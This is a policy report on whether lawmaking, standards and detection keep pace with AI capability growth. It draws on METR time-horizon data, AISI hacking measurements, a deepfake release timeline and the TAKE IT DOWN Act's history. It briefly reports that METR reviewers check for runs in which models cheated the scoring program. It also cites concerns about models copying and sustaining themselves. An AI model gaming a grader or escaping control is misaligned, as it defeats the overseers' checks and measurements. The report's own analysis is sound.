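# How Fast Institutions Adapt Compared with How Fast AI Capabilities Grow

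## What is being compared, and where does gradual release come in?

The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, but the Act's duties for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (Liu, *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, 2026). In one year of that wait, AI programming agents went from reliably completing tasks that take a human under ten minutes to completing some that take about half an hour, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts.

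The pacing problem is the claim that law and institutions change more slowly than the technology they govern. For AI, the practical question is whether, once one level of AI begins to cause harm, institutions can have a working response in place before the next level arrives. People who favour releasing AI in steps, including as models that anyone can download, generally assume that institutions can.

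### Models, generations and institutions

Generative AI models produce text, images, sound or video. Training adjusts a model's weights, also called parameters, a very large set of numbers that store what the model has learned. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and lets customers use the model through a website or a programming interface (an API), so the developer can watch for misuse, change the model or switch it off.

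An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run and modify. Nobody can recall them once they are released. In July 2026 more than a hundred companies signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter in favour of such models. Even the letter concedes that developers cannot control released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. The open-weight lag is the time between the release of a closed model and the release of an open-weight model of similar capability. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2026) puts it at only a few months.

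A capability generation is an improvement in what available models can do that is large enough to change a harm or defeat a defence. For telephone fraud, a voice-cloning program that needed ten seconds of someone's speech would count as a new generation if older programs needed an hour. Product names are a poor measure of progress because companies rename models for many reasons, and a chatbot with a new version number may have much the same abilities as the previous one.

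Four kinds of institution have to respond to such steps.

- **Legislation** binds everyone in a territory and carries penalties, but a parliament has to agree on it first.
- **Technical standards** are documents in which expert committees, such as those of the International Organization for Standardization, set out how to do something, for instance how to manage the risks of an AI system. Following them is usually voluntary until a law or a contract demands it.
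- **Detection tools** are programs that estimate whether a text, picture or recording came from AI. They are software, but schools, publishers and online platforms lean on them much as they lean on rules, and their makers must rebuild them as generators change.
- **Professional rules** are what courts, universities, journals and professional bodies require of the people who work under them.

A response's value depends on both how soon it arrives and its useful life, meaning how long it keeps working. A detector that takes a company three months to build and fails six months later may protect people less than a law that takes three years to pass and lasts for twenty.

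### The argument for gradual release

Gradual release means making AI available in successive steps of capability or access, so that society can adjust to each step before the next. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue of safety measures for standards writers, describes two ways to do this. A developer can offer a hosted model to a few selected customers and then gradually to more people, which leaves time to find faults while the system is still easy to update or withdraw. Or the developer can offer the model through an API first and publish the weights later, once it is confident that the risk is small.

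Either way, the developer controls who gets a capability and when, but the benefit to society depends on what everyone else does in the meantime. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) call this adaptation, which they define as reducing the expected harm from a capability while taking as given that it exists and how far it has spread. For example, a firm can defend against targeted scam emails by making its staff's contact details harder to find, training staff to spot the emails, or planting false documents on its servers to limit the damage from a theft. Adaptation can be reactive, after harm has occurred, or proactive, in anticipation of it. Bernardi and colleagues also see adaptation as a way to keep the benefits of open models, since without it the main way to avoid unacceptable harm from those models is to restrict them.

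The case for gradual release then has three premises:

1. **Exposure.** Wide use of weaker models reveals harms while those harms are still limited.
2. **Learning.** Institutions learn from the harms and respond.
3. **Timing.** The response is in place before stronger models arrive.

The argument can fail even if its premises about exposure and learning are both true. Suppose that lawmakers need thirty months to respond to a harm and that a new capability generation arrives every twelve. Even if they learn the right lesson, their law takes effect when the models they had in mind are two generations old. The law may still work if they drafted it broadly, so a slow response isn't necessarily useless. The timing premise is a claim about durations, so one can check it by measuring how long institutions take to respond and how much model capabilities advance in that time.

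The deadline is stricter with open weights because no company can withdraw an open-weight model once it is released. Institutions that start responding when a closed model with a dangerous capability comes out have only until an open-weight model matches it. Institutions that foresaw the danger have longer. Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy, calls the whole period between foreseeing a dangerous capability and its wide availability an adaptation buffer.

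OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has made the fullest case for gradual release of hosted models. Its 2023 *Planning for AGI and beyond* argued for deploying successively more powerful systems on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), the company's term for AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. OpenAI wrote that a gradual transition gives people, policymakers and institutions time to understand what is happening, adapt the economy and "put regulation in place". It also cautioned that slowing down might be important to give society enough time to adapt.

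Two years later, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explained that exposure rests on the assumption, which the company now holds, that AI progress is continuous, so the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. If AI instead advanced in one sudden jump, people could learn little about tomorrow's systems from today's, and extreme caution would make sense. OpenAI says it reasoned this way in 2019, when it at first withheld its text generator GPT-2. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), fast.ai, a group that teaches machine learning, welcomed that delay as "some breathing room". OpenAI's chief executive restated the policy in April 2026 in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), writing that society has to contend with each successive level of capability, and that society and technology co-evolve, "and that requires time".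 None of the three OpenAI texts gives a figure for how much time.

The argument for gradual release of open weights is nearly as old. EleutherAI, a group of volunteers building a free equivalent of OpenAI's GPT-3, explained its reasons in *Why release a large language model* (2021). GPT-3 already existed and had caused no catastrophe, so the group was confident that models of that size were safe enough to study. It wanted outside researchers to study them before larger ones became truly dangerous. It also argued that attacks using language models required countermeasures, which secrecy would not provide, and that withholding the model would gain little time, because OpenAI itself had estimated a lead of about six months at best. But EleutherAI would not release a model of truly unprecedented size, because nobody could know what such a system might do.

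In a related argument, the companies behind the 2026 letter say that openness lets many people find flaws and build safeguards, and they want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". Requiring demonstrated harm has some appeal as a guard against rules for imaginary dangers. It also makes timing more important, because waiting for a demonstration uses up some of the time available to prepare a response.

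Other writers on open weights do give numbers, but for how much time is available, not how much institutions need. Nathan Lambert, an advocate of open models, wrote Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* in April 2026, after the AI company Anthropic announced a model with strong hacking abilities and gave only a few partners access. Lambert says open models reproduce a closed laboratory's capabilities after 6 to 18 months, and calls this delay a "total blessing". The delay's usefulness depends on how much of the most important software can be repaired during months of private access to such a model, which the essay leaves open.

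In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Scott Alexander, who declares himself neutral on open weights, puts the lag at about six months and offers a political theory of why gradual exposure might work. He argues that the public hates preparing for disasters but loves reacting to them, so governments will act after the first "foreshock". On this theory, AI will double the effectiveness of bioterrorism before it multiplies it a thousandfold, and the first small attack will provoke a crackdown. Alexander also states the best objection, which is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that no attack may happen between those two points, leaving no warning to learn from. He thinks it more likely that attacks will become more frequent as they become deadlier, and that hacking will get people's attention in any case.

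Exposing society to new AI capabilities can also harm people. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt counts greater public awareness of AI's risks among the benefits of open weights. But Greenblatt also estimates, with great uncertainty, that open models able to help amateurs make biological weapons would cause around 100,000 deaths a year in expectation, mostly through a small added chance of a pandemic. Greenblatt still thinks the benefits, mainly a lower risk of humans losing control of later AI, probably outweigh this harm, but declines to campaign for release. Greenblatt expects open weights to become harmful on balance once models can substantially speed up AI research or copy and sustain themselves without help.

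### The pacing problem before AI

The American sociologist William Ogburn gave the first well-known account of the problem in his 1922 book *Social Change*. Ogburn separated material culture, such as machines and transport, from the "adaptive culture" of laws, customs and organisations that adjust to it. Material culture usually changes first, and Ogburn called the delay before the rest catches up a cultural lag. Some of the reasons for the delay were procedural, such as the fact that most American state legislatures then met only every two years. Others were social. For example, injured factory workers needed compensation laws, but the legislatures that had to pass them represented everybody. Ogburn thought that only measuring each case could show whether a lag was long or harmful.

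The encyclopedia entry *Cultural Lag* lists later objections to the idea, including that two parts of a culture may change at different speeds without either being "behind", and that the slower part is not necessarily the one that should change. For example, a court that refuses to relax its rules of evidence for a new technology may be doing its job.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why acting earlier is no simple cure: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted by Evgeny Morozov in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012). By the time the need is plain, he wrote, change has become expensive and slow. Gradual release is in effect an attempt to escape this dilemma by revealing the consequences while the technology is still easy to alter. It makes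 most sense for a hosted model, which its developer can alter at any time. Releasing a model's weights openly also lets everyone discover the consequences, but the developer can no longer alter the copies people have downloaded.

In 2011 the legal scholar Gary Marchant applied the idea to law. He argued that the gap was widening because technology was speeding up while legislatures were deadlocked, regulators had grown rigid and courts remained slow. He expected that outdated rules would govern some problems and that others would have no meaningful oversight.

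Current assessments of AI describe a similar problem. Bengio and colleagues write that the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. They also give an example of how a new technique may defeat a defence. Some governance schemes use the amount of computing power used in training to decide which models need extra care, but developers have since found ways to make models more capable by using more computing power when they answer. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early can entrench measures that do not work and waiting for proof can leave people exposed. They therefore do not conclude that governments should simply move faster. In *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), published by ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technologies, Lan Xue of Tsinghua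 University calls the pacing problem "probably the greatest challenge" for effective governance.

Most of the policy specialists in a small 2024 survey expected the mismatch to last. For *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) ran a policy Delphi, a survey in several rounds that maps where experts disagree, with European officials, academics, campaigners and a few people from industry. One item in the first round stated that over the next ten years AI development would be "too fast for governments to keep up, resulting in regulatory gaps". Of the 22 people who answered that round, 45% thought this likely and 36% very likely, which is 81% in all, or about 18 people, and 86% called it undesirable. Only two of the 22 came from industry, and the survey took place in mid-2024, before most of the AI Act applied.

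One expert on the panel rejected the idea that regulation necessarily lags, calling it an old argument that is "not universally true", because laws that name no particular technology can set expectations that new inventions have to meet. When Ojanen and colleagues asked in the second round what would keep European AI rules up to date, the panel ranked money and staff for enforcement above technology-neutral wording.

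### Dating a response

In a study of embodied AI (robots and other machines that combine AI with a physical body), Liu distinguishes two ways institutions can be slow. Observational lag is delay in seeing a change, and institutional lag is delay in acting on it once it is visible. If robots take over carrying goods in a warehouse while the workers go on picking and packing, employment statistics still show the same people in the same jobs. A labour ministry that relies on those statistics has nothing to react to, however quickly it could act. Better reporting would help the ministry, but not a parliament that has known about a problem for three years and cannot agree on a bill.

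Liu also sets a test for when institutional lag ends. A response counts as substantive when it changes an enforceable obligation, opens a formal regulatory or competition review, activates a funded scheme or delivers material support. Speeches and early consultations do not count, which is useful because governments often announce things quickly.

Five dates are enough to time most responses, and each has a counterpart for every kind of institution:

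| Date | Law | Technical standard | Detection tool | Professional rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm visible | First public evidence of the harm | The same | The same | The same |
| Response proposed | A legislator or government publishes a bill | A committee opens a project | Developers describe a method | A professional body publishes a draft |
| Response adopted | The legislature passes the final text | The standards body publishes the standard | Developers release a working tool | The body approves the rule |
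| Response in force | Duties bind people | Firms apply it, or a law or contract requires it | Schools, platforms or others use it on real material | Members must follow it |
| First enforcement | An authority or court applies it to someone | An auditor or customer rejects work that falls short | A user acts on a result | The body sanctions a member |

Response time runs from the first public evidence of a harm to a working answer, normally from "harm visible" to "in force". Other pairs of dates give very different results for the same case. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, but the last of the high-risk duties will apply about four years later. An EU law also formally "enters into force" soon after publication, even if most of its duties start years later. For the timing premise, the date that matters is when somebody has to behave differently.

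The "harm visible" date is the most open to dispute. Victims usually know about a harm before the public does, and researchers sometimes warn of it before there are any victims, so counting from the first public evidence makes institutions look somewhat faster than they seem to the people harmed. The date of first enforcement is also hard to interpret, because a law with no cases may be one that everybody obeys or one that nobody applies.

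## How long is a generation of AI capability?

Analysts measure how fast AI capabilities grow by counting releases, following an index that combines many tests, or estimating the length of the tasks a model can complete. None of these methods measures capability generations directly, because whether an improvement changes a harm or defeats a defence depends partly on the people using the model.

### Counting releases

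Model releases are easy to count, but they come much faster than real steps in capability. The testing firm Artificial Analysis counted four Gemini 4 models released by Google DeepMind within seven weeks in the autumn of 2026. Even on the fastest estimates of progress below, seven weeks is only about half the time ability takes to double. Counting each release as a generation would make a generation less than two weeks long, which is too short for any legislature to respond.

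Some releases bring no measurable gain in capability. METR, a research non-profit that tests AI systems, re-examined the March and November 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. The March version succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a person 3.5 minutes, and the November version did the same on tasks that take 3.6 minutes.

A small change in version number can also hide a large gain in capability. Cotra (2026) pointed out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, yet METR's time-horizon estimate rose from about five hours to about twelve. And a model can improve without a new name. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a later checkpoint (a saved state of a model in training) of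 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview broke through a simulated network that no model had beaten before.

### Combining tests into an index

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for comparing models. Each one is useful for only a short time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) explains that a bad model and an extremely bad one both score 0%, so the benchmark cannot distinguish them. The benchmark also cannot distinguish the best models once they all score near 100%.

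Researchers combined many benchmarks using a method related to item-response theory, the statistics behind many school examinations. The method gives each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty, choosing the values that best explain all the known scores. A model from 2023 and a model from 2026 may never have been tested on the same benchmark, but they can be placed on one scale through other models that share benchmarks with each of them. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the result as the Epoch Capabilities Index.

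The index covers more kinds of ability than a single benchmark, and its scores began rising roughly twice as fast in early 2024. But its points have no everyday meaning, so it can't show that one model is "twice as capable" as another, and it gives no doubling time.

The acceleration also may not be general. Epoch AI found it on three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and laboratories can therefore train models by rewarding correct ones. It did not find the same acceleration on the benchmark WeirdML V2, though it had too little early data to be confident. More recently, METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on a similar index, AECI, have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR thinks AI probably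 drove much of that gain, but has no decisive evidence.

### How METR measures a time horizon

A time horizon expresses ability in a unit that anyone can understand, which is human working time. METR's method has five steps.

1. **Set the tasks.** The current suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They range from looking up a fact to jobs that take an expert more than a day. Each has clear instructions and a program that scores the result.
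2. **Time people on them.** METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average and asks them to work as fast as they can. Typically about four people attempt each task. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, an average that one very slow person distorts less than the ordinary mean.
3. **Run the model.** METR connects the model to software that lets it use tools and take many steps, then has it attempt each task six times. Reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated the scoring program.
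4. **Fit a curve.** Models usually fail more often on longer tasks. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line, to the results.
5. **Read off the horizon.** The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through a 50% chance of success.

The curve has the formula

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

where p is the chance of success and t is the human time. The number α is higher for more capable models, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At 50%, the left side is zero, so the horizon is t = 2^(α/β).

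If β is about 0.69, each doubling of task length halves the odds of success. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours then has odds of 1 to 1 at two hours, 2 to 1 at one hour and 4 to 1 at half an hour. Odds of 4 to 1 are an 80% chance, so the model's 80% horizon is only 30 minutes. The tasks it can do reliably are therefore much shorter than its 50% horizon.

Models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so the horizon also isn't the length of time a model works. And a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model has a 50% chance of completing every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

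### How fast horizons have grown

METR estimates the doubling time by fitting an exponential trend to the horizons of the leading models, plotted against their release dates. For models released from 2019 to 2025, the doubling time is 196 days, or about six and a half months, with a confidence interval of 162 to 223 days. At that rate, horizons grow about 3.6-fold in a year.

Growth has been faster since 2023. Using its current suite, METR estimates a doubling time of 131 days, with an interval of 107 to 161, or about sevenfold growth a year. For models since 2024 alone, the estimate is 89 days, but it is based on few models and METR gives no interval for it.

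The choice of tasks affects these results. METR estimated a doubling time of 165 days for the period since 2023 with its previous suite of 170 tasks, and 131 days with the new one. The models were mostly the same, but the new suite lowered the estimated time horizons of the GPT-4 versions and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR considers the new suite better but acknowledges that the two suites measure slightly different things.

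In November 2026, METR published a further measurement, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Its full title includes the warning that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months. That is some 110 days, near the fast end of METR's earlier interval for the period since 2023. The newer measurement therefore shows no slowdown, and the seven-month figure is a poor guide to the present.

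### How far to trust the figures

The main difficulty is that the tests have too few tasks long enough to measure the newest models. In early 2026, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described the expanded suite as "nearly saturated". Only 31 of its 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the times for the others. As a result, Opus 4.6's horizon of about twelve hours had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. The November update includes much longer tasks, but most of their human times are also estimates.

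Uncertainty about how long tasks take people affects individual models' horizons more than the doubling time. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results with that uncertainty included. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but no version of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. This is because if every task takes twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon doubles and the slope of the trend stays the same. The doubling time would be less certain if METR had given its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, because their times would make long tasks look shorter than they are. The analyst did not have the data to check this.

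Doublings of the time horizon do not all represent equal improvements in capability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 models without assuming that tasks get steadily harder for AI with the logarithm of the time they take humans. They found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The leading models crossed this easier range between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, so some of the rapid growth in those years overstates their improvement. This effect cannot explain growth since then, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

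The tasks are also tidier than most work. METR says its human times are like those of a new hire or freelancer who knows nothing about the project, and it expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work. When it asked models to design AI evaluations for its own researchers, a task that needs judgement, staff found none good enough to use, although Anthropic's Opus 5.5 came close. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a similar result at Epoch AI, where none of six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the organisation's standard for an employee.

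*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the investor Ramez Naam (2026), estimates this gap using data from inside OpenAI and Google. Naam found that the 80% horizon on real research work was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The horizons implied by METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the chart would predict. If that is right, capability at ordinary work is improving more slowly than the doubling times suggest, and institutions concerned with jobs have longer to adapt.

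It is less reassuring about misuse, because a criminal can choose the tasks that models do well. For example, a program can check whether an attempt to break into a computer worked.

### Hacking

AISI applies METR's approach to hacking. In its tasks, a model has to find and exploit weaknesses in isolated computer systems, and AISI's experts supplied or estimated how long each task takes a human. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave the first public estimate, which was that the length of tasks models complete half the time was doubling roughly every eight months. AISI described this as an upper bound.

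In February 2026 AISI revised the figure to 4.7 months for models since late 2024, this time requiring 80% reliability. The earlier estimate was eight months at both reliability levels, so the change in level does not explain the drop. AISI recalculated the trend leaving out one model at a time and got between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so no single model produced the result. This range is narrower than a confidence interval would be because it does not include other uncertainties, such as the choice of tasks.

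Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did much better than even the faster trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether they marked a lasting acceleration. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, the longest takes 12, and Mythos Preview completed all six in every attempt. AISI limits how much text a model may process on each task to keep results comparable over time. Without that limit, models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon, so its figures understate what an attacker could do by letting a model process more text.

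For hacking, doublings can also be roughly converted to generations. AISI reports that in 2023 models were completing apprentice-level tasks, which need less than a year's experience. In 2025 they began to complete tasks that typically need more than ten years' experience. In 2026 Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in six of ten attempts. Each of these advances plausibly changes who can attack whom, and they came about two years and then one year apart. At AISI's successive doubling times, that is around three doublings per generation. However, the simulated network was small and undefended, so the last advance may change less in practice than it appears to.

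### Images, voices and video

Time horizons are not a useful measure for deepfakes, which are synthetic images, recordings or videos of real people, because making one is not a long task. The relevant factors are whether a deepfake convinces anyone, how much skill it takes to make, and whose face or voice it can copy. A list of releases and their dates is a better measure, provided it includes only releases that let people do something new when they misuse them.

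This rule leaves out some famous announcements. OpenAI demonstrated its video generator Sora in February 2024, but the public could not use it until that December. In March 2024 the company described Voice Engine, which copies a voice from 15 seconds of speech, but gave it only to a small group of partners. Each release below gave the public a new ability.

| Date | Medium | Release | What a misuser could newly do |
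|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Image | Stable Diffusion, with downloadable weights | Make sexual or defamatory images on a home computer, with the safety filter removed |
| January 2023 | Voice | ElevenLabs' public test version | Copy a voice from a short recording, using a website |
| March 2023 | Image | Midjourney version 5 | Make photographs of public figures that fool many viewers, such as one of Pope Francis in a white puffer jacket |
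| December 2024 | Video | Tencent's HunyuanVideo, with downloadable weights | Adapt a good video generator to a particular person's likeness, outside any company's control |
| March 2025 | Image | Image generation in OpenAI's GPT-4o | Forge receipts and other documents with readable text |
| May 2025 | Video | Google's Veo 3 | Make video with matching speech and sound from one written request |
| December 2025 | Image | Photo editing by xAI's chatbot Grok on the social network X | Sexualise a stranger's posted photograph with a one-line request |

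There were seven steps in the 40 months between August 2022 and December 2025. Within a single medium, the gaps between steps ranged from five months to two years. Voice has only one entry because later programs differ mainly in needing shorter recordings, and a minute of someone's speech found online was already enough for a fraudster in early 2023.

Only some of these steps came from better pictures. Stable Diffusion and HunyuanVideo mattered largely because people could download them, and Grok's editing mattered because it was built into a social network that already hosted the photographs. A company can therefore cause a new generation of harm by changing who has access to an existing ability.

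The list depends on judgement, and someone who counted only changes in realism would get different dates. It also gives the wrong interval for detection tools, because a detector may fail on a new generator's output even if that generator enables no new kind of misuse.

The measures give these intervals:

| Domain | Measure | Interval | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2019–2025 | METR's 50% time horizon | Doubles in 196 days (162–223) | High for the trend on tidy tasks, low for ordinary work |
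| Software, since 2023 | METR's 50% time horizon | Doubles in 131 days (107–161); about 3.6 months in the November 2026 update | Medium, because the result shifts with the choice of tasks |
| Many benchmarks | Epoch's index | No doubling time; progress about twice as fast since early 2024 | Medium, and strongest for programming and mathematics |
| Hacking | AISI's 80% time horizon | Doubles in 4.7 months (4.1–5.0 with any one model left out) | Medium, with the newest models ahead of the trend |
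| Hacking | Steps in the skill level of completed attacks | One to two years per generation | Low, from three steps |
| Images, voices and video, 2022–2025 | Releases that enabled new misuse | Five months to two years per generation within a medium | Low, because the list depends on judgement |

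## How long does a new law take?

Between 2022 and 2025, the public gained a new way to misuse each medium (images, voices and video) every five months to two years. The United States took almost seven and a half years to pass a federal law against sexual deepfakes, and websites then had another year before they had to remove the deepfakes. Most of the time it took to pass the law went by before a senator introduced the bill.

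### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The U.S. federal *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime to knowingly publish, or threaten to publish, intimate images of an identifiable person without their consent. It covers real images and "digital forgeries", its term for deepfakes. Publishing images of adults is a crime only if the publisher intended or caused harm. The maximum prison sentence is two years for images of adults and three for images of minors. Platforms that host users' posts must also remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

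The harm from deepfake pornography has an unusually clear starting date. On 11 December 2017, *AI-Assisted Fake Porn Is Here and We’re All F**ked* (Cole, 2017) described how a Reddit user called "deepfakes" had put actresses' faces into pornographic videos, using open-source software and a clever training method. VICE's *Deepfakes Were Created As a Way to Own Women’s Bodies* calls Cole's article the first in-depth one on the subject, and adds that by mid-January 2018 other users had built an application that made the method easy to use.

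| Step | Date | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Harm visible: first in-depth article | 11 December 2017 | – |
| Response proposed: senators introduce the bill | 18 June 2024 | 2,381 |
| Response adopted: the president signs it, and the criminal ban takes effect | 19 May 2025 | 335 |
| First enforcement: first conviction | 7 April 2026 | 323 |
| Removal duty in force for platforms | 19 May 2026 | 42 |

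The whole sequence took 3,081 days, and 77% of them came before the bill.

Most of the delay came after Congress had noticed the problem. Axios' *Lawmakers plunge into "deepfake" war* (2019) reports that Senator Ben Sasse introduced a bill against malicious deepfakes in December 2018, the day before a government shutdown. That was 375 days after Cole's article. In Liu's terms, the observational lag was about a year, and the remaining 2,006 days before the 2024 bill were institutional lag.

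Sasse's bill expired within two weeks, when that Congress ended. Others followed, but by July 2019 legal and technical experts considered the early attempts "too broad, too vague or too weak", according to Axios' *A shaky first pass at criminalizing deepfakes* (2019). Part of the difficulty was that much of the alarm concerned elections, businesses and public order, while the people already being harmed were women in faked pornography. The first federal deepfake law, which took 739 days to arrive, had the same emphasis. According to WilmerHale's *First Federal Legislation on Deepfakes Signed Into Law* (2019), it was part of a $738 billion defence bill and required a report on how foreign powers might use deepfakes as weapons. It did nothing for the women in faked pornography.

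Congress came closer to a law on faked images in 2022, when it let victims of "revenge porn" sue in federal court. But the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) notes that the 2022 law does not explicitly mention faked images, so whether it covers them remains unsettled.

Hardly anyone opposed the TAKE IT DOWN Act after Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar introduced it. A Senate committee approved the bill 43 days after its introduction, and the full Senate passed it by voice vote 125 days later (GovInfo, 2024). The House of Representatives received it on 4 December 2024 but did not vote on it. Digital Policy Alert's *Notice-and-removal obligations for platforms under the TAKE IT DOWN Act* reports that the bill lapsed when that Congress ended on 3 January 2025 and that its sponsors reintroduced it on 16 January. The Senate passed it again 28 days later, the House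 passed it 74 days after that, and the president signed it after another 21 days.

So the Senate had to pass the measure twice, and the restart added 72 days. The measure spent much of the remaining time waiting for a place on the calendar. Disagreement didn't cause that wait, and a better-written bill would not have prevented it.

The criminal ban took effect when the bill was signed, since people can stop publishing such images at once. Platforms had a grace period of 365 days to set up a way to receive and handle requests, longer than the 335 days the bill spent in Congress.

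Prosecutors acted quickly. In *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Ohio reports that federal agents arrested the first person convicted under the Act in June 2025, within six weeks of its signature. The man had more than 24 AI platforms on his phone, and had harassed at least six women with real and AI-generated nude images. Most of the 323 days before the conviction were therefore ordinary court time. (Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Klobuchar Mark One Year of TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026) dates the conviction to 9 April, but the prosecutors' announcement and a report in The Washington Times (2026) both put the plea on 7 April.)

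He also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene images of children, which were crimes before 2025, so prosecutors could have charged him without the new law. The Act matters more when someone posts a single fake of a former partner and makes no threats, because older federal law offered little protection against that.

Enforcement against platforms began with letters. The week before the deadline, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, reminded 15 large companies of their duties (FTC, 2026). Just after the deadline, it warned 12 makers of "nudify" tools, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude, that they appeared to be breaking the law. The FTC can seek up to $53,088 for each violation, but these letters did not impose penalties.

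### What the wait cost, and what it bought

The federal figure overstates how long some victims waited, because American states also make criminal law. WilmerHale's *Bipartisan Group of Legislators Unveils Bill to Address Threat of “Deepfake” Videos* (2019) reports that Virginia's criminal penalties took effect on 1 July 2019. That was 567 days after the harm became public and almost six years before the federal ban. IAPP (2026), an association of privacy professionals, says almost every state now has criminal rules on deepfakes. A victim's wait therefore depended on where she lived, and differing state laws are poorly suited to images that cross borders in seconds.

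The delay had some value for the people drafting the federal law. The Congressional Research Service counts six states whose highest courts have upheld laws against publishing intimate images without consent, even though American courts are strict about limits on speech. The federal ban shares several features with those laws, such as the requirement that the publisher acted knowingly and an exception for matters of public concern.

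The 48-hour removal duty lacks that record. Critics argue that platforms will take down lawful images to be safe and that the person who posted them has no way to appeal. The Act's wording also leaves it unclear whether the duty covers deepfakes. The criminal section names both "intimate visual depictions" and "digital forgeries", but the removal section names only "intimate visual depictions". The Congressional Research Service says a court could conclude that platforms need not remove deepfakes, though the Act defines a digital forgery as a kind of intimate visual depiction, which favours including them.

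Better generators may have made the criminal ban more useful. The Act defines a digital forgery as an image that a reasonable person could not distinguish from an authentic one, and it covers any "technological means", so the definition still applies when a new kind of model appears. But it might not have covered the 2017 videos. Cole wrote that the best-known one, of the actress Gal Gadot, would not fool anyone who looked closely.

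Cole's article also contains an early version of the argument for gradual release. Alex Champandard, an AI researcher, told her that everyone needed to know how easy such fakes were to make, so that researchers could build detectors and internet policy could improve. He thought the videos were, "in a strange way", a good thing. The public did find out, and Congress eventually learned the right lesson, but the federal response took years, and Champandard had expected forgeries to become indistinguishable from real videos within months.

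### Bills that never become law

Any average response time calculated from enacted laws makes legislatures look faster than they are, because it leaves out failed bills, which have no response time.

The *DEEP FAKES Accountability Act* (LegiScan, 2019) is a typical failed bill. Representative Yvette Clarke introduced it on 12 June 2019 to combat disinformation by restricting deepfake technology. It reached a subcommittee 16 days later and went no further. Clarke tried again in 2021 and 2023, without success.

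The NO FAKES Act is more comparable to the TAKE IT DOWN Act. It would give people a right to control digital replicas of their voice and likeness, which matters to singers and actors as well as to victims of abuse. Its sponsors published a draft in October 2023 and introduced the bill in the Senate on 31 July 2024, six weeks after the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Both bills lapsed on 3 January 2025. The sponsors reintroduced NO FAKES on 9 April 2025, but neither chamber had voted on it by the end of that year.

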